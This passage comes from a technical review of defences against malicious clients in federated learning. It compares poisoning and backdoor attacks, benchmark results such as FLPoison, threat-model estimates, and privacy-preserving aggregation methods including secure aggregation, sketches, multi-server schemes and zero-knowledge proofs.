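A server can also flag a client for a person to investigate. A hospital could confirm that it treats mainly children, or an engineer could inspect a client's camera. The updates don't contain this information, so a review can settle cases that a score computed from them can't. Neither Karimireddy and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested this kind of review.

Review would be easiest in a network of a few hospitals, where one visit might explain months of unusual updates from a client. It would be much harder with phones. Lee and colleagues' FEMNIST experiment had 60 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, or 90,000 updates, so flagging 1% of them would create 900 cases. The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the client's word, since a malicious client can falsely claim to have rare patients.

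## When do these defences fail against a deliberate attacker?

Honest clients' updates differ from one another, and attackers can avoid detection by keeping their own updates within the range of those differences. Early defences assumed that an attacker with few clients must send very large updates to outweigh the rest, and that a server can easily spot them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues explain in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this is the intuition behind norm clipping. The assumption holds for a single attacker who wants to ruin the model in one round. But *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that limited changes to many parameters can disrupt training or plant a backdoor, and reported that its attack evaded every defence that existed at the time.

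### Small deviations that add up

Suppose 50 clients take part in each round, and honest clients' values for one parameter vary around a common mean with standard deviation σ. Ten attackers all send a value half a standard deviation below the mean. If the honest values are normally distributed, about 62% of honest clients are farther from the mean than the attackers are, so no attacker stands out.

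Together the attackers move the round's average by 10/50 × 0.5σ = 0.1σ. Chance differences among the 40 honest clients typically move it by about 0.13σ, so the server cannot detect the shift in the average either. But the attackers push in the same direction every round, so after 100 rounds their shifts add up to 10σ, while the chance differences partly cancel and come to about 1.3σ. In real training the damage would be smaller, because honest clients pull the model back as it drifts.

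Comparing whole updates doesn't expose the attackers. If honest values vary independently across d parameters with standard deviation σ, an honest update is about σ√d from the mean, and a malicious one is half as far away. A rule that scores clients by their distance from the others would therefore rate the attackers as the most normal. An autoencoder trained on ordinary updates would probably also give malicious updates low reconstruction errors, since they are closer to the centre of its training data than most honest updates are.

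### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. Eight attacks altered updates and seven poisoned the training data, though some of those seven also altered updates. The models were LeNet-5, a small network, trained on MNIST, and the larger ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. All clients took part in every round, and their data were either IID or split using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5.

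The benchmark also compared FedSGD, where each client takes a single training step per round, with FedOpt, where each client trains for longer before reporting. FedOpt here amounts to FedAvg with equal weights. The benchmark covered 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. The table shows accuracy under FedSGD, averaged over the defences.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
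|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% | 52.1% | 42.8% |
| Reversed signs | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| Fang attack | 67.6% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 29.1% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 26.0% | 66.8% | 50.6% |

The last three attacks send updates that stay close to the honest ones. On MNIST, they reduced accuracy by less than ten percentage points when clients had similar data and by more than 60 when they did not. Malicious updates are harder to detect when honest clients differ more from one another, so a defence that has passed only IID tests may fail in a network of hospitals with dissimilar data.

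The "A Little Is Enough" attack did little harm on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's original formula for the deviation, which makes it too small for that dataset unless someone tunes it by hand. But in the EnCAgg experiments, the same attack left median aggregation with only 31.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A good result against one version of the attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

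Two crude attacks, random noise and reversed signs, did more damage on average across defences on CIFAR-10 than the three attacks that stay close to honest updates. Some of those defences barely restrict an update's size or direction, so the averages don't show that noise would defeat a good filter. But a server still needs to check for obvious outliers as well as subtle ones.

### Which defences handle both altered updates and poisoned data?

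The next table shows averages over both training methods and both kinds of data split. A good defence has high accuracy when attackers alter updates and a low attack success rate when they poison data. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the clients whose updates lie farthest along it. SignGuard removes updates of unusual length, then groups the rest by their proportions of positive and negative values and keeps the largest group.

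| Defence | Accuracy, altered updates, MNIST | Accuracy, altered updates, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, poisoned data, MNIST | Attack success, poisoned data, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
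| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLAME performed the most consistently of these methods across attacks. FLTrust was better than FLAME against altered updates, but nearly half of the attempts to exploit poisoned data succeeded against it on CIFAR-10. DnC had a similar weakness on MNIST. Results varied most for the distance-based filters, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which were excellent against poisoned data on CIFAR-10 but less accurate than plain averaging when attackers altered their updates on MNIST.

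Bucketing did worse than no defence in all four columns, even though it had improved every median-type rule in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. Krum keeps only one bucket's average, which a single malicious client may have spoiled. These results suggest that bucketing can protect unusual honest clients while making the system much less secure.

Non-IID data weakened nearly all the defences. Averaged over both datasets and both ways of training, accuracy when attackers altered updates fell from 83% to 61% for FLAME and from 86% to 67% for DnC. FLTrust fell only from 84% to 80%, because its reference does not come from the clients. Multi-Krum reached 53% on non-IID data, the same as plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, whether attackers alter updates or poison data.

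Some methods also depended heavily on their settings. FoolsGold, which lowers the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another, failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not carry over to that dataset. A hospital network using such a method would have to tune it without knowing which clients were malicious.

### Why backdoors leave weak traces

A backdoor barely changes overall error because ordinary test images do not contain its trigger. In FLPoison's simplest backdoor attack, malicious clients added the trigger to about a third of their training images and trained normally. Averaged over all defences and settings, accuracy was 94.2% on MNIST and 69.7% on CIFAR-10, within 1.5 points of the accuracy without an attack. Yet the trigger worked 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10.

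Divergence is a weak sign for a different reason. A client that plants a backdoor also trains on clean images, so much of its update resembles honest training. Suppose the honest part has length 1 and the backdoor adds a part of length 0.3 at a right angle to it. The whole update then has length

√(1 + 0.09) = 1.04

and its cosine with the honest part is 1/1.04, or 0.96. Clipping would hardly shorten it, and FLTrust would give it nearly full trust if the server's own update matched the honest part.

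Reconstruction error may also miss the backdoor. If an autoencoder rebuilt the honest part of the update perfectly and lost the backdoor, the error would be 0.09/1.09, or 8% of the update's squared length. Honest clients' average errors in FedREDefense's tests were 18% to 36%, so a backdoor this small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

Attackers can make the signs even weaker by dividing a trigger among several clients so that none trains on all of it, choosing inputs that honest clients rarely hold, or adding a training penalty for straying from normal behaviour. These methods make the attack more complicated. Zhang and colleagues found that the elaborate backdoor attacks often worked less well than the simple one, because they depended on settings that suited only some datasets.

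Scaling up the update to strengthen a backdoor also made it easier to notice. In FLPoison, a scaled attack succeeded 57% to 58% of the time and lowered accuracy on MNIST to 69.9%. The simple attack did better without scaling, but FedREDefense did not test the unscaled version.

The traces are sometimes strong enough to detect. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum kept attack success below 10% for both IID and non-IID data. On MNIST, attack success was 12% to 19% with IID data but 44% to 55% with non-IID data. Poisoning a third of the images is also a lot, and poisoning fewer might escape a distance check, though the trigger would be less reliable.

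### When attackers approach half of the clients

All of FLPoison's defences except FLTrust assume a limited number of attackers, and most require an honest majority. Protection weakens well before attackers make up half of the clients, as the median shows. Suppose 50 clients each send a value for one parameter, the honest values follow a normal distribution, and every attacker sends a value lower than all the honest ones. The table shows where the median then falls.

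| Attackers among 50 clients | Honest values that the median averages | Typical distance below the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 20th and 21st lowest of 45 | 0.14 standard deviations |
| 10 (20%) | 15th and 16th lowest of 40 | 0.32 standard deviations |
| 24 (48%) | The lowest two of 26 | 1.8 standard deviations |

With 24 attackers, the median still lies between honest values, as guaranteed, but they are those of the two most extreme honest clients. With 26 attackers, it would come from the attackers. The distances are in standard deviations, so a bias of the same number of standard deviations does more damage when honest clients differ widely.

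Krum and clustering methods fail once attackers form the largest group of similar updates, because the server then treats the honest clients as outliers. With 50 clients, Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 attackers, and Bulyan's covers at most 11.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on MNIST with 5, 10 and 24 attackers among 50 clients. As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24, average accuracy under three strong attacks that alter updates fell by about 35% for Krum and 20% for FLAME, but only about 1% for FLTrust and DnC. DnC's result is surprising because the method assumes an honest majority. DnC decides how many clients to remove based on the number of attackers, which a real server would have to guess.

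FLTrust and DnC were much less stable against backdoors. As the number of attackers rose, they lost the most accuracy and had the largest increases in attack success of the four defences tested. FLAME kept the lowest attack success rate. Anyone citing a result at 48% attackers therefore needs to specify the kind of attack as well as the defence.

In principle, a defence does not need most clients to be honest if it uses a reference from outside the round, such as Li and colleagues' public data, or scores each client separately, as FedREDefense does. But its scores may still miss subtle attacks.

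### How reliable are the published tests?

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30% relied on MNIST alone, about half used IID data, and about 40% used only simple attacks such as noise, reversed signs or flipped labels. Only 24% considered very large networks of devices, and 4% measured results for individual clients.

The choice of dataset can change how effective a defence appears. When 20% of clients were attackers using the Fang attack, the trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are simple enough that a model may stay accurate whatever the defence does.

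The way researchers divide the data among clients also changes the result. Many papers use a group split, which gives each group of clients extra images of one class. Clients in the same group then have nearly identical data, which makes honest updates easier to recognise. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues measured the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack as 75% with the most uneven group split and 59% with a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.1. Without an attack, accuracy was about the same for both splits. The original tests of FLTrust and FLGuard used the easier group split.

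Studies also differ in their baseline training methods. An earlier study trained on MNIST for 2,000 rounds with a single step per client per round, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% within 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. Slow training gives attackers more rounds to do harm, so some of a defence's apparent weakness may be due to a poor training method.

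Few papers test an attack designed for their own defence. Khan and colleagues tested such an attack against FLDetector, which scores each client by how far its updates diverge from its own predicted behaviour. The server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and from the change in the shared model, then averages the distance between the predicted and real updates over several rounds. It splits the clients into two clusters by this score and removes the cluster with the higher scores.

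The adaptive attackers' updates deviated from FLDetector's predictions about as much as honest clients' updates did. Khan and colleagues tried 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers, from 5% to 20%. FLDetector missed at least one attacker in 30 of them and every attacker in 20. It also excluded many honest clients. On Fashion-MNIST with single-step training and 20% attackers, it removed 62% of the honest clients and still missed 30% of the attackers.

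Even without the adaptive attack, FLDetector detected every attacker on slightly altered versions of two simpler datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater differences between FEMNIST's writers, which make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones.

Overall accuracy can also hide harm to particular groups. In one test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one. Under attack, the trimmed mean's overall accuracy was 48%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27%, because the common class raised the overall figure.

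*BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, found that several popular attacks and defences performed worse than their original papers reported. Some defences also lost a lot of accuracy or took much longer to run than FedAvg. Results in attack papers can be exaggerated too, so an apparently weak attack in one study and an apparently strong defence in another may come from similarly optimistic tests.

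Autoencoder defences have had less independent testing. None of the 17 defences in FLPoison uses an autoencoder, and neither do the three that Khan and colleagues re-tested. The closest thing to a re-test is a 2025 comparison by Ben Ghali and colleagues, in which FedCAM failed on non-IID data, but they were promoting a rival autoencoder method. The published tests of FedCAM, FedCLEAN and FedNIA don't show how well an autoencoder would detect coordinated deviations that stay within the normal variation among honest clients' updates.

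### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on federated learning greatly overestimates the threat. Attack papers often assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million Android devices. An attacker would have to buy or break into them, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone able to do all this could make money more easily through fraud or ransomware.

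"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) estimates that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients to poison their data, and 0.01% to alter their updates, which requires deeper access to the device. If a server picks 50 clients at random, a round contains at least one compromised client about 5% of the time at the first limit and 0.5% at the second. If 20% of clients were compromised, nearly every round would contain several.

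Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with altered updates. On Purchase, another classification benchmark, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with poisoned data and to 76.4% with altered updates. The paper's figures for FEMNIST conflict. The introduction gives losses of 2 points from poisoned data and 10 from altered updates, while the results section gives about 5 and 2 points respectively.

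Their conclusion that even undefended averaging is highly robust in practice goes too far, because a loss of nine points on Purchase is serious when only one client in 10,000 is malicious. They also measured damage by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. As they note, one attacker who sends a large enough update can stop a plain average from learning anything further. The highest accuracy may then come from before the attack, so it doesn't show that training survived.

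Their case for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and did not fall with the other two. Clipping also needs little computation. Its number of operations grows in proportion to the number of clients, while Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number, which is a problem if 5,000 phones take part in each round.

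Later evidence partly supports them. Khan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, trained a language model on posts by more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 clients per round. The Fang attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were attackers. The paper says in one place that plain averaging was unaffected when attackers made up less than 5% of clients, and in another that the threshold was 2%. However, the server used the Adam optimiser, which limits how far one large update can move each parameter, so the result may not apply to ordinary FedAvg. *BackFed* also recommends drawing clients from a large pool and taking small steps on the server.

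The 2021 tests did not include backdoors. Clipping did almost nothing against backdoors in FLPoison, though the share of attackers there was much larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that the service provider keeps out fake accounts. If an attacker can register thousands of them cheaply, the cost of breaking into real phones no longer limits the attack.

The estimate for phones does not apply to hospitals either. In a network of five hospitals, one compromised hospital is 20% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, so they did not test such attacks on small networks. Their argument covers only deliberate attackers, and two of the five hospitals could still have faulty cameras.

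## Can the server score clients if their updates must stay hidden?

Most of the scoring methods described so far keep the raw data on the client but require the server to read each client's update, which can reveal that data. In a simple model of what people type, training changes only the parameters for words the user has typed, so the server can find those words by looking for non-zero entries in the update, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out. With images, the server can try to reconstruct the training data by gradient inversion, the technique used in AdaAggRL. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such reconstructions are most accurate early in training. Clients can hide their updates to prevent this, but the server then has nothing to score.

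### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates. Suppose two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on a secret random number, 40. The first adds it and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. When the server adds the two messages, the secret number cancels, leaving a sum of 8 and a mean of 4.

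The server would receive the same messages if the updates were 28 and −20 and the secret number were 15. It therefore can't distinguish two ordinary clients from a pair in which one client's update is −20.

With only two clients, each could work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum. Real systems use many clients, each of which shares secrets with others. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, which the server uses to remove the leftover masks.

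FedAvg still works when updates are hidden, because each client can multiply its update by n_k before masking it. Krum, the median and the autoencoder methods do not work, because the server must see individual updates or models. FedAgain's server would have to rely on clients to report D_k accurately, as well as E_k. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop clients from submitting harmful updates.

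Bucketing is a partial solution. The server could run secure aggregation separately in each bucket of clients and compare the bucket averages. Larger buckets would hide each client better, but a single attacker would then spoil an average that includes a larger number of honest clients.

### What noise does to the scores

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person's data. With a privacy parameter ε, removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5, so a smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

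If the server adds the noise after scoring, the scores stay clean, but the clients must trust the server with their updates. Otherwise each client adds noise to its own update before sending it. With d parameters and noise of standard deviation s in each, the average squared length becomes

‖Δ_k‖² + d · s²

For a million parameters and s = 0.01, the noise adds about 100 to the squared length of each update. An honest update of length 5 grows to √125, or about 11.2, and two clients with identical updates would be about 14 apart instead of 0. An autoencoder cannot rebuild the noise, because random numbers have no pattern for a short code to store, so almost all of the 100 goes into every client's squared reconstruction error.

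If all clients add the same amount of noise, the server can raise its thresholds to allow for it. But a malicious client can leave the noise out and send a harmful update of length 11.2. That is no longer than an honest update with noise, but more than twice as long as an honest update before noise is added.

Direction is more reliable if the server has a clean reference, such as FLTrust's. After the noise is added, an honest update that matched the reference perfectly has a cosine of 5/11.2, or 0.45, and a reversed update has −0.45, so the server can still tell them apart.

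Noise also makes the shared model less accurate. In a test with ten clients and no poisoning, Yue and colleagues measured 73.4% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST without noise and 59.2% with noise at ε = 1.2. They found that robustness and privacy measures can increase data leakage when misused or combined.

### An autoencoder test with differential privacy

In *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Alonso and Alishahi (2024) tested detection on MNIST with ε between 0.1 and 30. They scored images rather than model updates, despite the title. They added 500 to 5,000 subtly altered images to about 10,000 clean ones and tried to remove the altered images.

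For ε up to 1, the loss varied too much to be useful, so they measured accuracy in batches of 200 images and discarded a whole batch if its accuracy was 0.2 below normal. For ε of 5 or more, they discarded individual images whose loss was more than 0.03 above normal.

| Altered images added | Found, ε ≤ 1 | Clean images lost, ε ≤ 1 | Found, ε ≥ 5 | Clean images lost, ε ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
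| 500 | 100% | 50.8% | 94.8% | 36.1% |
| 1,500 | 10.6% | 84% | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 43.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 38.5% |
| Average | 77.7% | 83.6% | 95.7% | 41.0% |

The 77.7% average overstates how well the method detected altered images at low ε. With 3,000 altered images, it caught them all only because it discarded every image. With 1,500, it discarded clean images far more often than altered ones.

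Even at ε = 30, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless, it lost 27% to 36% of the clean images, so noise is not the only problem. At ε = 5, the normal loss was 2.30, the same as for a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten digits, so the underlying model may have learned very little.

Alonso and Alishahi acknowledge that the autoencoder is unreliable below ε = 5 and recommend higher values, which weaken privacy. They also call for tests on other datasets, attacks and noise levels. More fundamentally, their algorithm examines images that clients submit, although federated learning is supposed to keep those images off the server. The study therefore shows little about how well an autoencoder would detect malicious updates that contain privacy noise.

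### Scoring a short sketch of each update

TW-Fed, from AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, hides the full updates but lets the server see a short summary of each. It trains a detector of network attacks on 20 simulated hospital gateways, the small computers that connect medical devices to the network. The model has 119,812 parameters. Each client multiplies its update by a public random matrix R to get a sketch of 1,024 numbers:

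p_k = R · Δ_k

Random projections roughly preserve angles, with a typical error in the cosine of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the sketches and calculates each sketch's cosine with it, s_k. It then updates the client's trust:

new trust = 0.9 · old trust + 0.1 · logistic(12 · (s_k − 0.10))

The logistic function maps a cosine of 0.5 to 0.99, 0.1 to 0.5, and −0.5 to almost zero. In the next round, the client multiplies its update by its trust τ_k and its amount of data n_k, adds the masks and sends the result. The server adds up these messages and divides the sum by Σ n_k τ_k.

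With 30% of the clients relabelling attacks as harmless traffic, accuracy was 97.1% for TW-Fed, 92.1% for Krum and 82.1% for FedAvg. A backdoor succeeded 6.8% of the time against TW-Fed and 91.5% against FedAvg. With half of the clients malicious, FedAvg's accuracy under label flipping fell to 61.8%. The flipped labels alone do not explain such a low figure, because 80% of the test traffic was harmless and a model that labelled everything harmless would have scored 80%.

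With masks and sketches, clients sent 9.7% more data. The reported extra time on a Raspberry Pi was only 0.09 seconds per round, but that figure depends on TW-Fed's larger messages uploading faster than FedAvg's (0.16 seconds versus 0.21).

The sketch does not determine the update, because it gives 1,024 equations for 119,812 unknowns, but it can still leak data. A server could search for examples whose update would produce the same sketch, just as it could search for examples that match a full update. Each traffic record has 46 features, so the sketch has about as many numbers as 22 records. The data of a gateway with tens of thousands of records is hard to reconstruct this way, but the data of a gateway with very few might not be. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues say that sketches offer no cryptographic guarantee of privacy and suggest adding noise if necessary.

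A client can also send a sketch that does not match its update. The server sees the sketch and the masked update but cannot check that they belong together, or that the client has applied its trust weight. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data. Nine have a trust weight of 1 and send +1, while the tenth has a trust weight of 0 but ignores it and sends −20. The server calculates (9 − 20) / 9 = −1.2, slightly worse than the −1.1 from plain averaging. The researchers acknowledge that the server cannot verify the weighting. The attackers they tested only poisoned data and otherwise followed the protocol, so the good results do not cover this attack.

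A client that knows R in advance can hide an attack even if it reports its sketch truthfully. At least 118,788 independent directions leave the sketch unchanged, so the client can add a harmful combination of them to an honest update. Restricting a random harmful vector to these directions would remove less than 1% of its squared length.

### Splitting updates between two servers

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, which removes the need to trust the client's sketch. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. A value of 3, for example, could become 10 and −7. Neither share alone reveals the value, but each server can add and subtract the shares it holds, and combining the two servers' results gives the correct total.

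The servers' projection matrix contains only +1 and −1, so each server can compute its share of a client's sketch without contacting the other, and the sketch necessarily matches the client's update. If the servers keep the matrix secret until the clients have sent their shares, clients cannot deliberately make changes that the sketch fails to reflect. The servers compare the sketches using secure computation, exclude suspicious clients and combine the full updates of the rest.

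This makes the calculation much faster because multiplying hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange data. A private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for one round with 32 clients and 11 million parameters. With ABBR, the same filter took about 133 seconds. ABBR introduces small errors in the distances, so it also shortens long updates in case a malicious one gets through.

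Privacy depends on the two servers not sharing what they receive. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) object in *Armadillo* that one organisation can rarely keep its own servers properly isolated, while using an outside server adds work and risk. Hospitals that already belong to separate organisations might find this isolation easier.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) also uses several servers but relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. It can run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Clients multiply their encrypted updates by a common secret number, so the servers can decrypt and compare the results without learning the updates' true size. With 100,000 parameters and 200 clients, Krum required 26 GB of communication and FLTrust required 0.5 GB.

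This method may reveal more about a client's update than intended. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt r · Δ_k multiplied, parameter by parameter, by their own reference update. They know the reference, so they can divide by its non-zero entries and recover the client's update apart from the common factor r. Gradient inversion in AdaAggRL needs only the direction of an update, so hiding r may give little protection.

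### Proofs about a hidden update

With a single server, a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its update is true without revealing the update. The client first commits to the update by sending an encrypted form that it cannot change later. It then proves, for example, that the update's length is below a limit.

These proofs can require a lot of communication and computation. In *RoFL* (2021), a client training a model with 262,000 parameters had to send 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. The server needed 19 to 20 seconds to check and add each client's update, or about 17 minutes for 50 clients if it handled them one at a time.

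RiseFL, from *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), reduces the computation by checking the update's dot products with random public vectors. The average square of these products gives a rough estimate of the update's length. The products are in effect a sketch, but unlike TW-Fed, RiseFL proves that they come from the committed update. According to the paper, the approach can also check cosine similarity.

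*Armadillo* reduces how often the server has to wait for clients. It needs three exchanges of messages regardless of how many clients take part, whereas an earlier system with similar protection needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. *Armadillo* also finishes when malicious clients try to disrupt it, while *RoFL* has to stop.

The costs below come from different tests and machines, so they show only the rough scale.

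| Method | Test | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private FLAME, two servers | 11 million parameters, 32 clients | 14,840 s per round | about 17,200 GB between servers |
| ABBR with FLAME's filter, two servers | 11 million parameters, 32 clients | 133 s per round | about 3.7 GB between servers |
| PRoVeFL with a limit on each parameter, two servers | 500,000 parameters, 200 clients | 3.5 s per server | 20 MB per client |
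| *RoFL* with a length limit, one server | 262,000 parameters | 19–20 s of server time per client | 75 MB per client |
| TW-Fed, one server | 119,812 parameters, 16 clients per round | 0.1 s of server time per round | 9.7% more than FedAvg |

A harmful update can have a valid proof. Ma and colleagues state that malicious clients can send any false value within the permitted range. Reversed updates still pass a length limit, and a client that trains on flipped labels would pass both a proof-based check of correct training and FedREDefense's test.

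*SLVR* (2025) checks accuracy as well as length. Several parties use secure computation to test each hidden model on validation data from randomly chosen clients, and they reject updates whose length exceeds a multiple of the median. The server therefore doesn't have to rely on errors that clients report about themselves. However, malicious clients may supply some of the validation data, and a model from a hospital with rare cases may do badly on other clients' images.

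Clients may also want proof that the server applied its filter honestly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a server to prove that it excluded updates by their cosine similarity and combined the others correctly. The server can produce the proofs, and others can check them, within minutes. The proofs also hide how many clients the server rejected, which makes it harder for attackers to learn the filter's threshold. But the server still reads every update. The researchers left out privacy from the server because they considered it too much for one paper to handle malicious clients, a dishonest server and private updates together.
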